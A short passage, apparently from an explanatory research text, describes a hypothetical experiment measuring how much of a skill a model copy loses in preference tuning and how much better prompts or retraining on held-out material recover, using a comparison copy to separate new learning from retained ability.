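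If the copy with the extra material got worse at it during preference tuning, the researchers would first try new prompts and worked examples, using separate questions to choose them. They would then retrain both copies on half of the material and test them on the rest. The retraining wouldn't reveal the held-out facts about the fictional people, so any accuracy above guessing would have to come from the earlier training. Retraining could teach the invented notation, and the score of the copy without the extra material would show how much. If the copy with the extra material reached 70% on new problems and the other reached 65%, most of the apparent recovery would be new learning. If the other reached only 20%, much of the skill had probably survived.

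The result would show how much of the drop in performance each remedy recovers. For example, of a 10-point drop, a better prompt might recover 4 points and retraining another 3, after subtracting gains from new learning. The ability behind the last 3 points might be lost, or recovering it might take a remedy that nobody had tried.
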